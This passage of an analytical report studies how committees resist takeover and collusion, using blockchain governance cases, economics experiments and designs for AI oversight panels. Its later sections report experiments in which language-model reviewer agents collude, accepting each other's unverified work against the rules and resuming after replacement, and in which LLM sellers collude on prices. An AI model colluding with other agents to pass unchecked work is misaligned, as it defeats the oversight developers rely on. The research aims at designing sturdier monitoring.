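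On Steem, one vote per holder gave the strongest protection, which weakened as the number of votes rose to 17. Steem's actual rule of 30 votes and cumulative voting both did about as badly as 17 votes. On TRON, where many holders voted for a single candidate, cumulative voting and a single full-weight vote were about equally good, and 30 full-weight votes would have been among the worst choices.

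On EOS, by contrast, the existing limit of 30 votes per voter gave the best protection, and cumulative voting the worst. EOS holders differed so much in which candidates they had supported longest that a lower limit would have scattered their votes. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues still recommend a small number of votes per voter for all three chains, but their results support this for EOS only if 30 votes is not an option.

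These results depend heavily on the assumption about which votes holders would drop. The largest holders, who mattered most, might have coordinated under a new rule, but a chain's past votes cannot show whether they would have.

The study also counted the smallest number of voters who could together have taken over each chain. On Steem, the number fell to one in March 2020, the month of the takeover. On TRON, it reached one in October 2019, although no takeover followed. A single voter in this count may be a proxy that votes for many holders, as it was on Steem, so a count of one doesn't mean that one person owned all the coins behind the vote.

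Taking over EOS usually required more voters to combine than taking over Steem did. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues argue that this stronger resistance explains why EOS avoided a takeover in December 2021, when Block.one planned to transfer coins worth about 6% of the EOS supply to another company. The producers passed a proposal that stopped Block.one from controlling the coins, and kept their positions. The explanation is plausible, but Steemit Inc. held a share of Steem's supply more than three times as large, and exchanges helped Sun.

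#### Two proposed defences

To avoid relying on ordinary voters, Li, Palanisamy and colleagues suggest setting aside a reserve of coins for defence. A program or trusted party would rank the candidates without counting the reserve, then use it to vote for the top n − k + 1. The reserve would not change who won an ordinary election. If Steem allowed four votes per holder, an attacker facing a reserve of 10 million coins would need another 42.5 million, though whoever controlled the reserve would become a target.

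Li, Xu and colleagues propose a delay before new votes take effect. A delay of a few days might well have kept the old witnesses on Steem in office, since Binance and Huobi soon withdrew their support and other holders responded within a day. But sitting members could also use the delay to freeze the coins of anyone about to vote them out.

### The cost of a high threshold

The best coefficient, k / (n − k + 1), rises faster and faster as k increases. For a committee of 21, it is 1 when a decision needs 11 approvals, 2.14 with 15, 3.4 with 17 and 10 with 20. If all 21 must approve, it is 21. A designer who worried only about takeovers would therefore require unanimity.

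But an attacker may be content to block decisions, which takes only n − k + 1 seats. Everyone else must then hold k seats to keep the committee working. The two sides have exchanged roles, so the stake the blocker needs, relative to everyone else's, is

max(n − k + 1, v) / max(k, v).

This is the reciprocal of the takeover resistance coefficient, so changing k or v to make a committee harder to take over makes it easier to obstruct by the same factor.

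If Steem had given each holder four votes, an attacker would have needed 81% of all voting coins to take control (4.25 times its opponents' stake), but only 19% to block every rule change (4/17 of their stake). Sun's company owned about a fifth of all coins. Once those coins could vote, he could have held four seats more or less permanently, even if every other coin had voted against him. Under Steem's actual rule of 30 votes per holder, a united majority could have kept him out of every seat.

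The effect of a high approval threshold depends on what happens when the committee cannot agree. On Steem, a deadlock left the existing rules in place, which favoured whoever had changed them last. The threshold first protected the witnesses' freeze, since Sun needed 17 seats to lift it. After he lifted it, the same threshold stopped the old witnesses from restoring it.

A lower threshold would have made both sides' changes easier to pass and to reverse. If Steem had required only 11 of 20 approvals, Sun would have needed 11 seats rather than 17 on the day of the takeover. That would have made little difference to him, because each holder had 30 votes, so a proxy with enough weight to win 11 seats could win nearly all of them. But the old witnesses could then have restored the freeze by winning back 11 seats.

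### Elected panels of five and seven

Jeong says the results apply wherever voters elect several decision-makers. That would include an AI oversight panel if, for example, coin holders or customers elected the operators on it. With one vote per customer, the number of customers on each side would replace stake.

The next table shows the best case for panels of five and seven, where v is low enough to give the highest coefficient. The last two columns give the share of all voting stake an attacker would need if everyone else opposed the attack.

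| Members (n) | Approvals needed (k) | Most votes per voter (v) | Coefficient | Stake to control | Stake to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | any number | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 83% | 17% |
| 7 | 4 | any number | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

If each voter had as many votes as there are seats, every coefficient in the table would fall to 1. A panel of five that needed four approvals would then be no harder to take over than one that decided by simple majority.

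The right threshold for any panel depends on what an approval triggers. If four of five members must approve an AI agent's actions, someone with a third of the stake could force every action into human review, which would be expensive but not dangerous. The same holder could keep a misbehaving system running if shutting it down also required four approvals.

An attacker also needs less stake if it can count on an honest member's mistake. Suppose a panel of seven needs six approvals and each voter has two votes, which gives a coefficient of 3. If the attacker can rely on one honest member to approve a particular kind of bad output, it needs only five seats, and the coefficient for passing that output falls to 5/3, or about 1.67. The calculation would change if the panel drew its members at random from a larger pool.

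In a panel like Cohere's, the developer appoints the members, so there are no votes to limit and an attacker can't gain control by acquiring stake. The attacker would have to influence the developer, tamper with the models or gain access to the settings that determine which models serve. A higher threshold would still help if the attacker had to corrupt the models one at a time. It would not stop someone who could change the settings, because replacing five models would be as easy as replacing three.

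## How committee size affects collusion

A would-be cartel has to persuade more members on a panel of nine than on a panel of three. If the developer draws members at random, the larger panel is also less likely to start with a corrupt majority. But each vote matters less on a larger panel, so each member has less reason to examine the work carefully. Extra members also add little protection against collusion if they are not independent of the existing ones.

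### The chance of drawing a corrupt majority

Suppose a developer draws n members at random from a large pool, and a share p of the pool is corrupt. The chance of drawing at least k corrupt members is

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n. If 20% of the pool is corrupt and two of three members must approve, there are three ways to draw exactly two corrupt members, each with a chance of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%. Adding the 0.8% chance that all three are corrupt gives 10.4%.

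The table uses the same pool. The last column gives the chance of drawing at least n − k + 1 corrupt members, enough to block a good output.

| Members (n) | Approvals needed (k) | Chance they can pass a bad output | Chance they can block a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 7 | 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| 21 | 11 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
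| 21 | 15 | under 0.001% | 10.9% |

Under a simple majority, increasing a panel from three members to seven removes about two-thirds of the risk that corrupt members pass a bad output. Requiring more approvals can reduce this risk more than adding members. A five-member panel that needs four approvals is less likely to pass a bad output than a seven-member panel that decides by majority, but corrupt members could block good outputs on about a quarter of these five-member panels.

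The same trade-off appears in *Strict voting threshold (e.g. 99%) instead of 2/3?*, a discussion about Ethereum's design. One participant had considered accepting a block if either 42 of 50 validators or 90 of 135 approved it. An attacker who controls a third of the pool has less than one chance in a trillion of reaching either threshold. However, the attacker could block a decision in over 99% of the smaller committees and slightly under half of the larger ones.

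Ethereum set a minimum committee size of 128. According to the design guide *Part 2* on eth2book.info, Vitalik Buterin wanted an attacker with a third of all validators to have at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance, about one in a trillion, of getting two-thirds of a committee. He calculated that this required 111 members and rounded up to the next power of two. The guide's calculation gives 109. *Part 2* justifies the extra margin on the grounds that an attacker might gain some influence over the random numbers used to select committees. The minimum now has little practical effect because committees that vote at the same time pool their votes.

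No small panel can come close to that level of safety. The same attacker would control a panel of seven that needs five approvals 4.5% of the time. Ethereum draws new committees every 6.4 minutes, so even a small risk would soon add up.

The formula assumes a pool so large that drawing one corrupt member hardly changes the chance of drawing another, but a developer may have only ten suitable models. If two are corrupt, the chance that a panel of three includes both is 6.7%, and a panel of five cannot have a corrupt majority.

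A larger panel is worse if most of the pool is corrupt. When 60% of the pool is corrupt, the chance of a corrupt majority on the panel rises from 65% with three members to 83% with 21. The formula also does not apply to EOS or Lisk, because voters chose the members and an attacker could concentrate its votes on the seats it needed.

### Why the number of seats can mislead

In November 2019 EOS New York, the producer that had criticised vote trading, alleged that a single entity managed six registered EOS producers, citing matching registration details for their websites. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since one contractor could have registered the sites for several clients. A registered producer also does not necessarily hold a seat.

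If the claim was true and all six producers held seats at once, the 21-member committee would have had at most 16 separate decision-makers. The owner would have needed one more producer to block a decision and nine more to pass one.

An AI panel can have the same problem if several operators run the same model. Suppose a panel has 21 seats, and each of three models fills seven of them. Any two corrupt models would then hold a majority. If each model has a 20% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 10.4%. This is the same as the chance of a corrupt majority on a panel of three independent members, and about a hundred times the chance on a panel of 21.

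Models can also be partly alike. If each member's score has an error with variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n scores has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent scores would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent members:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine members with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8 independent members. Twenty-one count as 1.9, and no panel with that correlation can count as more than 2, because the effective number of members, m, never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. If the correlation were 0.1, nine members would count as five. Finding less similar members would therefore improve this panel more than adding any number of members with the same correlation. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, since Hossain and colleagues measured 0.56 among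 three leading models.

The formula is exact for averaged scores when every pair of members is equally alike, but it is only a rough guide for majority votes. It measures shared error, not collusion.

### What the blockchains show about size

Lisk had 101 seats, nearly five times as many as EOS, and its delegates still formed coalitions. A large committee therefore does not prevent cartels, but size may still matter. Lisk also gave each holder 101 full-weight votes, compared with 30 on EOS, so its delegates had more votes to trade, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the extra seats.

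TRON's committee is slightly larger than EOS's and about twice as hard to take over, but that advantage comes from its voting rule.

Holding the voting rule fixed isolates the effect of size. If each holder has few enough votes, the takeover resistance coefficient is k / (n − k + 1) for a committee of n members that needs k approvals. Lisk needed 68 approvals out of 101, which gives a coefficient of 2, the same as a committee of 20 that needed 14. The extra 81 seats would not increase the stake an attacker had to buy. Someone who preferred to bribe members individually would have to recruit 68 instead of 14, but Lisk's coalitions suggest that organisers can bring many members together when each of them gains.

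### Persuading more members

To study how group size affects cartels, economists have had volunteers, usually students, run imaginary firms. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) compared markets of two to five firms that each chose how much to produce. Holding back output keeps prices high, and pairs did this more than groups of four.

Later work supports the pattern. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier results with two new experiments on 368 people and found that collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth tested whether larger groups just need more time to collude. Over 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually became collusive, but no group of four became permanently collusive.

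These studies concern tacit collusion, in which firms coordinate without talking. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) measured how much talking affects collusion. Each firm chose a price from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price won all the customers. Firms had no costs, so competition should have driven the price to 0 or 1. In the main experiment, the firms played first without communicating, then with a minute of typed chat before each round.

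| Firms | Average selling price without chat | Average selling price with chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Eight firms that could talk kept the price slightly higher than two that could not. Talking helped groups of four the most. After other groups of four lost the ability to chat, their price still averaged 67.0, compared with 6.0 for groups that had not yet talked. Operators of an AI panel can talk outside the system, so adding operators protects much less against collusion than the results without chat suggest.

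One reason larger groups find collusion harder is that each firm gets a smaller share. If n firms split the revenue equally, a firm that undercuts the others can take n times its usual share for one round, after which the others retaliate and nobody earns anything. Suppose a firm values the next round's money at δ times this round's. Continuing to collude then pays only if

δ ≥ (n − 1) / n,

which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.875 for eight.

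Colluding reviewers may not face this problem. If a developer pays each operator a fixed sum per approval, a larger panel does not reduce anyone's fee. Experiments that keep the incentives constant as the group grows are therefore more relevant, but their results conflict.

Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had groups of two to nine players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs for universal cooperation, universal defection and a lone defection were the same at every group size. Cooperation still fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine, and groups of four or more rarely or never got everyone to cooperate.

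They attribute the fall to uncertainty about the other players. If each potential partner has an independent 90% chance of cooperating, a player in a pair can be 90% sure that the other will cooperate. In a group of nine, the chance that all eight others will cooperate is only 43%.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, found no such effect in markets of two, three and four firms. When they held the incentives to collude constant, average output and profit did not depend on the number of firms. Choices varied more in smaller markets, so choices that seemed collusive and choices that seemed competitive were both more common there.

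The difference may come from how attractive cooperation was. Hanaki and Masiliūnas used a game that ended after a fixed 20 rounds, which in theory leaves no stable way to collude. Martinez-Martinez and Normann found that group size mattered less when the payoffs discouraged cooperation. Size may matter most where collusion would otherwise be common.

Both kinds of experiment probably exaggerate how well a larger panel resists collusion. In Fonseca and Normann's markets, every firm had to join the cartel because one firm selling at a low price could ruin it, whereas a cartel on a panel needs only k members. Going from three members to nine adds six seats, but under majority rule the organiser has to win over only three more people and can choose the most willing.

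### More LLM sellers, less collusion

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a similar test with language models. The sellers were copies of one open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, instructed to maximise long-run profit. They could see each other's past prices but could not message each other. The experiment had ten runs at each market size, each lasting up to 1,000 rounds.

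| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Average rounds until stable collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | 3% | never reached |

Adding sellers eventually prevented collusion, but did not reduce it steadily. Three sellers took only slightly longer than two to settle on a collusive price, and they raised the price further than two did. In their written reasoning, models in groups of three wrote confidently about matching their competitors' prices, while models in groups of five wrote about the danger of being undercut.

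Whether mixing models prevented collusion depended on how they differed. When a 14-billion-parameter model replaced one of a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, prices still rose 21%, although collusion took 458 rounds to develop. The larger model set a price and the smaller one learned to follow it. Stable collusion never formed between a language model and a simpler program that learned prices by trial and error. Preventing one of two sellers from seeing the other's past prices reduced the price rise to 7%.

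Stronger models may collude even in larger groups. Two copies of GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, raised prices by 57%, or by 42% when only one of them could see the other's prices. Keppo and colleagues did not test larger groups of GPT-5-mini, so five sellers may not be a general limit. Pricing also differs from reviewing, because a seller that cuts its price wins customers immediately, while a reviewer who rejects a bad output may gain nothing.

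### Less attention from each member

An operator on a larger panel has less influence on the verdict. If the other members are each independently right 80% of the time and the majority decides, one operator's vote changes the result in 32% of cases on a panel of three, 8% on a panel of seven, and 0.2% on a panel of 21. An operator who receives a flat fee could skip the checks on the 21-member panel and almost never affect the outcome.

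Splitting a fixed budget among more members can further reduce their effort. *Reward Schemes and Committee Sizes in Proof of Stake Governance* (Birmpas, Lazos and colleagues, 2024) models this problem for Cardano, whose coin holders delegate their votes to representatives. Some of the researchers worked for Input Output, the company that developed Cardano.

In the model, a representative who puts in effort x, between 0 and ½, votes correctly with probability ½ + x. Effort also attracts delegated votes, so a representative's voting power equals their share of the total effort. The system cannot verify which votes were correct, so it can reward representatives only for the delegation they attract.

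The obvious scheme divides a budget B in proportion to delegation. If each unit of effort costs a, and all n representatives behave alike, each settles on

x = B(n − 1) / (an²).

In a large committee, each representative's effort is roughly proportional to 1/n. Suppose the budget could pay for two representatives who were always right (B = a). With three representatives, each is right 72% of the time and the majority is right 81% of the time. With seven, these figures fall to 62% and 75%, and with 21, they fall to 55% and 66%. The majority's accuracy approaches 50% as the committee grows without limit.

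Birmpas and colleagues propose paying B/k to each representative who attracts at least 1/k of the delegation, and nothing to the rest. Here k is the number of paid places, which the designer must choose, rather than an approval threshold. In every stable outcome, exactly k representatives make an effort. When k is much smaller than n, they work harder than they would under proportional pay.

Birmpas and colleagues proved that if each extra unit of effort costs no more than the one before, no way of dividing the effort does better than giving it all to one representative. Suppose the budget buys 0.3 units of effort. One representative who makes all of that effort is right 80% of the time. If three representatives make 0.1 units each, each is right 60% of the time, and their majority is right only 65% of the time.

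Three representatives can do better than one if the cost of extra effort rises steeply. When the cost is x⁴, for example, three are better at budgets up to about 0.025, where both arrangements are right about 90% of the time. Above that, one is better. Three can also do better when representatives must learn the basics before they become useful, but only if the budget is large enough. With a small budget, one is better because each additional representative has to repeat the early learning.

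In this model, adding members on a fixed budget can make a panel less accurate even if everyone is honest. These results don't justify using a single overseer, because the model has no corrupt representatives, and one bribe would be enough to corrupt a committee of one.

Models may not put in less effort on larger panels as paid people do, but a developer with a fixed budget who adds judges must use cheaper ones or give each less time to reason. That can be worthwhile, as it was for Verga's panel of small models.

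### A reasonable size for an AI panel

The evidence best supports panels of about five to seven members, provided they have separate owners and differ enough in their errors. Without chat, collusion was weak among four human firms and did not become stable among five language models. If members are drawn at random from a pool that is 20% corrupt, the chance of a corrupt majority is about 6% with five members and 3% with seven. If members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, expanding the panel from seven to 21 triples the cost but raises the effective number of independent members only from 1.75 to 1.91.

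A three-member panel may be better if the developer can't afford a larger panel of good judges. A larger panel makes sense when the developer has many independently run models to choose from and can pay for a proper review from each member.

This range is a judgment from indirect evidence, because the experiments on group size studied sellers and players of simple games. The experiments on mutual acceptance, including Cahyono's, used only pairs of reviewers, so they don't show whether a third or fifth reviewer would have stopped the collusion.

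Adding seats also cannot correct a mistake that every available model makes, and it offers little protection when operators can talk privately or one owner can register under several names. A developer who can afford seven copies of one model would probably do better with three models from different companies, and could spend the rest on giving each one the full evidence and more time to examine it.

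## Rotation and replacement of members

The obvious response to collusion on a panel is to replace the members who collude. EOS voters could have done this at almost any moment because the software recounted their votes so often, but many of the same producers stayed in office for most of the chain's first two years.

### Why EOS producers kept their seats

Liu and colleagues counted 615 accounts that registered as candidates during the roughly 790 days they studied, but only 62 ever produced a block. About 25 accounts shared the 21 seats in a typical month, and about ten accounts produced blocks on more than 600 days. Membership became even more stable after September 2019.

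Turnover may have been low because voters were satisfied, so it does not prove collusion. But sitting producers had advantages that did not depend on how well they did the job. They earned coins for producing blocks, and many became some of the largest holders as a result. Because coins carried votes, this made them harder to remove. Challengers also had few people to appeal to, because few holders voted and proxies controlled most of the voting weight.

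EOS gave newer votes more weight, which probably helped the incumbents too. The weight of a new vote rose every week, so producers and their business partners had good reason to keep recasting theirs. If a small holder voted for a challenger and then forgot about it, that vote lost half its relative weight within a year.

Incumbents can also support each other, as alleged in the Huobi spreadsheet. HelloACM's *Are Top 20 Witnesses Voting Each Other?* measured this on Steem and Hive after the two chains split. On Hive, the average top-20 witness had votes from 12.65 of the top 20, compared with 4.5 on Steem. An outsider on Hive had to make up for that support with votes from elsewhere. But Hive's witnesses had recently resisted a takeover together, so they may have voted for each other out of trust.

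### How much power rotation moves

Some blockchains do not rely on voters to bring in new members. Their software changes some or all of the committee on a schedule.

| Chain | What changes | How often | Rotating members' share of blocks | Rotating members' part in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steem | 1 seat of 21 | every 63 seconds | 4.8% | one possible approval of a rule change |
| Lisk, after its reform | 2 seats of 103 | about every 17 minutes | 1.9% | no vote on which blocks are final |
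| Ethereum | all block producers and committees | every 6.4 minutes | all | all votes on blocks |
| Algorand | all committee seats | for each task | all | all votes on blocks |

#### Steem's virtual race

Steem gives its rotating seat to witnesses who rank too low to win an elected one. *How the new witness scheduling algorithm works*, a post about a software change in April 2016, compares the method to a race around a circular track. Each witness runs at a speed proportional to the votes it has received. Whoever finishes a lap next takes the seat for one round, then starts again from zero. If three of these witnesses have 3 million, 2 million and 1 million votes, the first serves in three of every six rounds, the second in two and the third in one.

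*Witness Earnings Weekly Report* (2019) calls the choice "weighted random", but the race described in the 2016 post involves no random draw, so there is no random number to manipulate. But anyone can work out who will serve next, and a large holder can speed up a favoured candidate by voting for it. Software bugs were a bigger problem at first. Before the change, some accounts got stuck in the seat for several rounds in a row and left only when somebody voted for them.

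In the March 2020 takeover, Justin Sun's candidates took all 20 elected seats. The old witnesses were then the most popular candidates without an elected seat, so the rotating seat must have gone mostly to them, but a single approval could neither block nor pass a rule change.

#### Lisk's random draw

After its reform, Lisk gave 101 seats to the delegates with the most weight. It filled two more each round by a lottery among the remaining candidates with a weight of at least 1,000 coins, in which a candidate's chance was proportional to its weight. In Lisk's example, a delegate with 10,000 of the 1 million coins behind all the candidates in the lottery could expect to serve once every 50 rounds and produce about 50 blocks a month. Under the old rules, a delegate needed more than 25 million coins to produce any blocks.

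The delegates themselves supply the random numbers. Each starts with a secret number and repeatedly applies a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The delegate then reveals the results in reverse order, one per block. Anyone can check a new value by hashing it once and comparing the result with the previous value, but only the delegate can predict the next one. The software combines the values revealed in the previous three rounds into seeds, which it uses to draw the two extra members and shuffle the order in which all 103 members produce blocks.

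A delegate can keep its value out of the random seed by skipping its block and forfeiting the block reward, but it cannot invent a convenient value. The last delegate to contribute can compare the results with and without its value and choose the one it prefers. Alustiza and Tiwari warn in *Define state and state transitions of Random module* that the seed has limitations and that some applications may need a safer source.

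Manipulating Lisk's draw would achieve little, because the two extra members it selects have no vote on whether blocks are final. According to Lisk's *Consensus algorithm*, only the 101 delegates with the most weight cast those votes, and 68 of them must agree. The draw gives smaller delegates some income and a reason to keep a computer running, but it would not reduce the power of a cartel of 68 top delegates.

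The community member cc001 proposed drawing the whole committee at random each round, with each candidate's chance proportional to its votes. Lisk rejected this because the membership would be very unstable and the system would need a good source of randomness. Ronin, another blockchain, uses a compromise described in its *Weighted Random Selection Specification for Validators*. It reserves some seats for trusted validators, gives others to the validators with the largest stakes, and fills the rest by a random draw weighted by stake.

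#### Full reassignment on Ethereum and Algorand

Every epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes, Ethereum's software randomly draws 32 block proposers and divides all active validators into new committees. It takes its randomness from a running value called RANDAO. Each proposer signs the epoch's number with its private key, and the software mixes a hash of the signature into RANDAO. eth2book.info compares this to passing a deck of cards around a table so that each player can shuffle it.

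*Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) notes that a proposer can influence the RANDAO value only by publishing or withholding its block, because only one signature is valid for each proposer and epoch. A proposer with the last slot in an epoch can therefore choose between two values. One with the last two slots has four choices, since it can publish both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither. One with the last k slots has 2ᵏ choices.

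The gain is usually small. Suppose someone owns 10% of the stake and would normally propose 3.2 of the 32 blocks. When they hold the last slot, picking the better of two draws gains them about half a block on average, after subtracting the block sometimes given up. They hold the last slot in one epoch out of ten, so the overall gain is about 2%. According to calculations on eth2book.info, an attacker with less than about half the stake cannot expect to turn a short run of slots into control of the whole draw.

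But blocks differ in value. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, found that manipulation is more attractive in their models when a missed block's trading profits pass to the next proposer, or when several blocks in a row are worth more than the same number apart. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a working program through which the owner of the last slots can auction the choice of draw, so manipulation may benefit someone other than that owner. Alpturer and colleagues report that missed slots are rare on Ethereum, so there is little sign of large-scale manipulation so far.

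Algorand uses a private lottery to choose the committee that agrees on each block. Each account combines its secret key with a public seed and the name of the task, and wins a place if the result passes a threshold. Others can verify a winning result but cannot calculate it beforehand, so a briber doesn't know whom to approach. *Practical Large-Scale Proof-Of-Stake Asynchronous Total-Order Broadcast* explains that such lotteries need an unpredictable seed. Otherwise an owner could open several accounts, see which one would win, and move all their coins into it.

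Sources disagree about whether anyone can bias Algorand's seed. Ferreira (2026) writes in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* that the private lottery eliminates the last contributor's advantage. A participant in *Minimal VDF randomness beacon*, a discussion among Ethereum researchers, argues that the last contributor can still gain by staying silent, much as on Ethereum. The second view is more convincing, because hiding the winners does not force them to contribute to the next seed.

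Even full reassignment on Ethereum changes only which validators serve together, not who belongs to the system. Every active validator serves on exactly one committee per epoch, so an owner with 20% of the stake casts about 20% of the votes before and after each reassignment. Validators learn their new committees between one and two epochs in advance.

A developer who appoints an AI panel can avoid most of these difficulties by drawing its members in private and telling nobody the result, not even the members. That works only if everyone trusts the developer. If the panel is supposed to check the developer's own systems, outsiders may reasonably want a draw they can verify.

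### One fixed panel or fifty fresh ones

Suppose a fifth of the overseers in a large pool are corrupt, and a developer randomly draws panels of five that decide by majority. Each draw has a 5.8% chance of producing a corrupt majority. The developer has 50 batches of work to review and can keep one panel for all of them or draw a new panel for each.

| | One panel for all batches | A new panel for each batch |
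|---|---|---|
| Chance that a corrupt majority controls at least one batch | 5.8% | 95% |
| Average number of batches it controls | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Chance that it controls all 50 | 5.8% | practically zero |

If each batch gets a new panel, and each panel has a 5.8% chance of a corrupt majority, the chance of at least one corrupt majority in 50 batches is 1 − (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰, or about 95%. Rotation doesn't change the expected number of corrupt batches, but it spreads them out. With rotation, the chance that corrupt majorities control more than seven batches is less than 1%.

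Whether rotation helps depends on how the damage builds up. Rotation makes success very unlikely for an attacker who needs control for a long time, for example to hide a system's misconduct month after month. But it is much worse than keeping the same panel if a single wrong approval could cause a disaster, because at least one of the 50 panels will almost certainly be corrupt. An attacker who can resubmit a rejected output needs only about 17 tries on average to reach a corrupt panel. A developer who rotates panels should therefore send any resubmission back to the panel that rejected it, or to a person.

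These figures assume that members are corrupt before the developer draws them. Rotation has a clearer advantage when members would become corrupt by exchanging favours over time. If a developer draws n members at random from a pool of N, the chance that two particular members both serve on the next panel is

q = n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Suppose one member does another a favour and expects repayment the next time they serve together. If the member values a benefit one panel later at a fraction δ of its value today, then a promised favour worth 100 points is worth, on average,

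100 × δq / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

The table uses panels of five and a δ of 0.95.

| Pool size | Chance that two given members both serve next time | Present value of the promised favour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (no rotation) | 100% | 95 |
| 7 | 48% | 90 |
| 10 | 22% | 81 |
| 20 | 5% | 50 |
| 50 | 0.8% | 13 |

Rotating five seats among seven candidates barely weakens a promise to return a favour later. A pool of 20 halves the promise's value, and a pool of 50 removes nearly all of it, but a developer may struggle to find that many suitable models. Operators can also get around rotation by paying each other immediately, as producers on EOS allegedly did. Rotation also doesn't help if most of the pool already belongs to the same cartel, because whichever members serve next can return the favour.

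### Replacing AI reviewers who already collude

Cahyono tested whether replacement works on AI agents that have learned to collude. The experiment used the mutual-acceptance game of Shi and colleagues, in which rewards encourage agents to approve a partner's work, but the rules forbid approval without a log that is too long to send. The agents checked Python functions for bugs. Both agents in a pair ran the same model (GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite).

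Cahyono let each pair play until both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes, then saved everything the agents remembered. This produced 15 saved histories per model, or 45 in total. Cahyono then restarted each history many times, changing one thing each time and usually running it for five more episodes. The main experiments and smaller trials came to 1,325 runs. Because every change started from the same histories, differences in how the collusion began cannot explain the results.

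The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work. A replacement agent is a copy of the same model with no memory of earlier episodes.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stopped without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stopped with notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Penalty without explanation | 66 | 100 | 98 |
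| Penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent replaced, reward continued | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both agents replaced, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents replaced, reward continued | 12 | 79 | 16 |

#### Ending the reward and adding penalties

As reported earlier, agents usually kept colluding after the reward ended. One DeepSeek agent that had read the notice that the reward had ended wrote, "the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." The protocol required it to reject, so the agent seems to have come to regard its habit of accepting as the rule.

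The penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted work without the complete log, which only cancelled the 10 points it earned if its verdict was correct. If the partner's work is right 90% of the time, an agent now loses 1 point on average by accepting it without the log and gains 1 by rejecting it. Obeying the rule is therefore better by only 2 points, and the agents in this test had to work out for themselves why their scores were lower.

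The audit message told them that they had broken the rule. Collusion then fell in all 15 GPT-6-Luna histories, but in only six of DeepSeek's and three of Gemini's. For GPT-6-Luna at least, the explanation reduced collusion far more than the lost points alone. In a small trial on database searches, with five GPT-6-Luna histories, both the audit message and the notice about the reward almost ended collusion. How persistent collusion is may therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

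#### Replacing one agent or both

After the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so the pair never colluded again. But the agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference. The remaining agent's habit evidently did not depend on loyalty to its old partner or on getting anything in return.

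When one agent was replaced and the reward continued, collusion usually returned. Cahyono counted it as re-formed if both agents accepted in at least two of the first five episodes after the replacement. It re-formed in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were replaced, it re-formed in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs.

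Using a different model for the newcomer did not prevent collusion from re-forming. It re-formed in 69 of 90 runs across all six model combinations, while it formed in 38 of 90 when both agents were new and came from the same two models. The newcomer's model mattered greatly. Collusion returned in all 15 runs when DeepSeek joined a Gemini colluder, but in only seven of 15 when GPT-6-Luna did.

Collusion mostly returned sooner after a replacement because the remaining colluder was already accepting, so the pair had to wait only for the newcomer. The newcomer always began by rejecting, then learned from its own rewards that accepting earned higher rewards. The colluder did not generally teach it to collude. When both ran the same model, only Gemini newcomers clearly accepted more often than agents in entirely new pairs. A DeepSeek colluder also influenced Gemini newcomers, which accepted in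 68% of their verdicts, compared with 44% for Gemini agents in new pairs with DeepSeek.

#### Wiping memory and repairing the rule

Replacing both agents was the same as wiping both memories, and it ended collusion completely once the reward had stopped. Cahyono also tested deleting only one part of each model's memory at a time (past messages, private notes or the reasons given for verdicts). Collusion continued in eight of the nine cases and ended only when GPT-6-Luna lost its past messages. DeepSeek colluded in at least 99% of episodes whichever part was missing.

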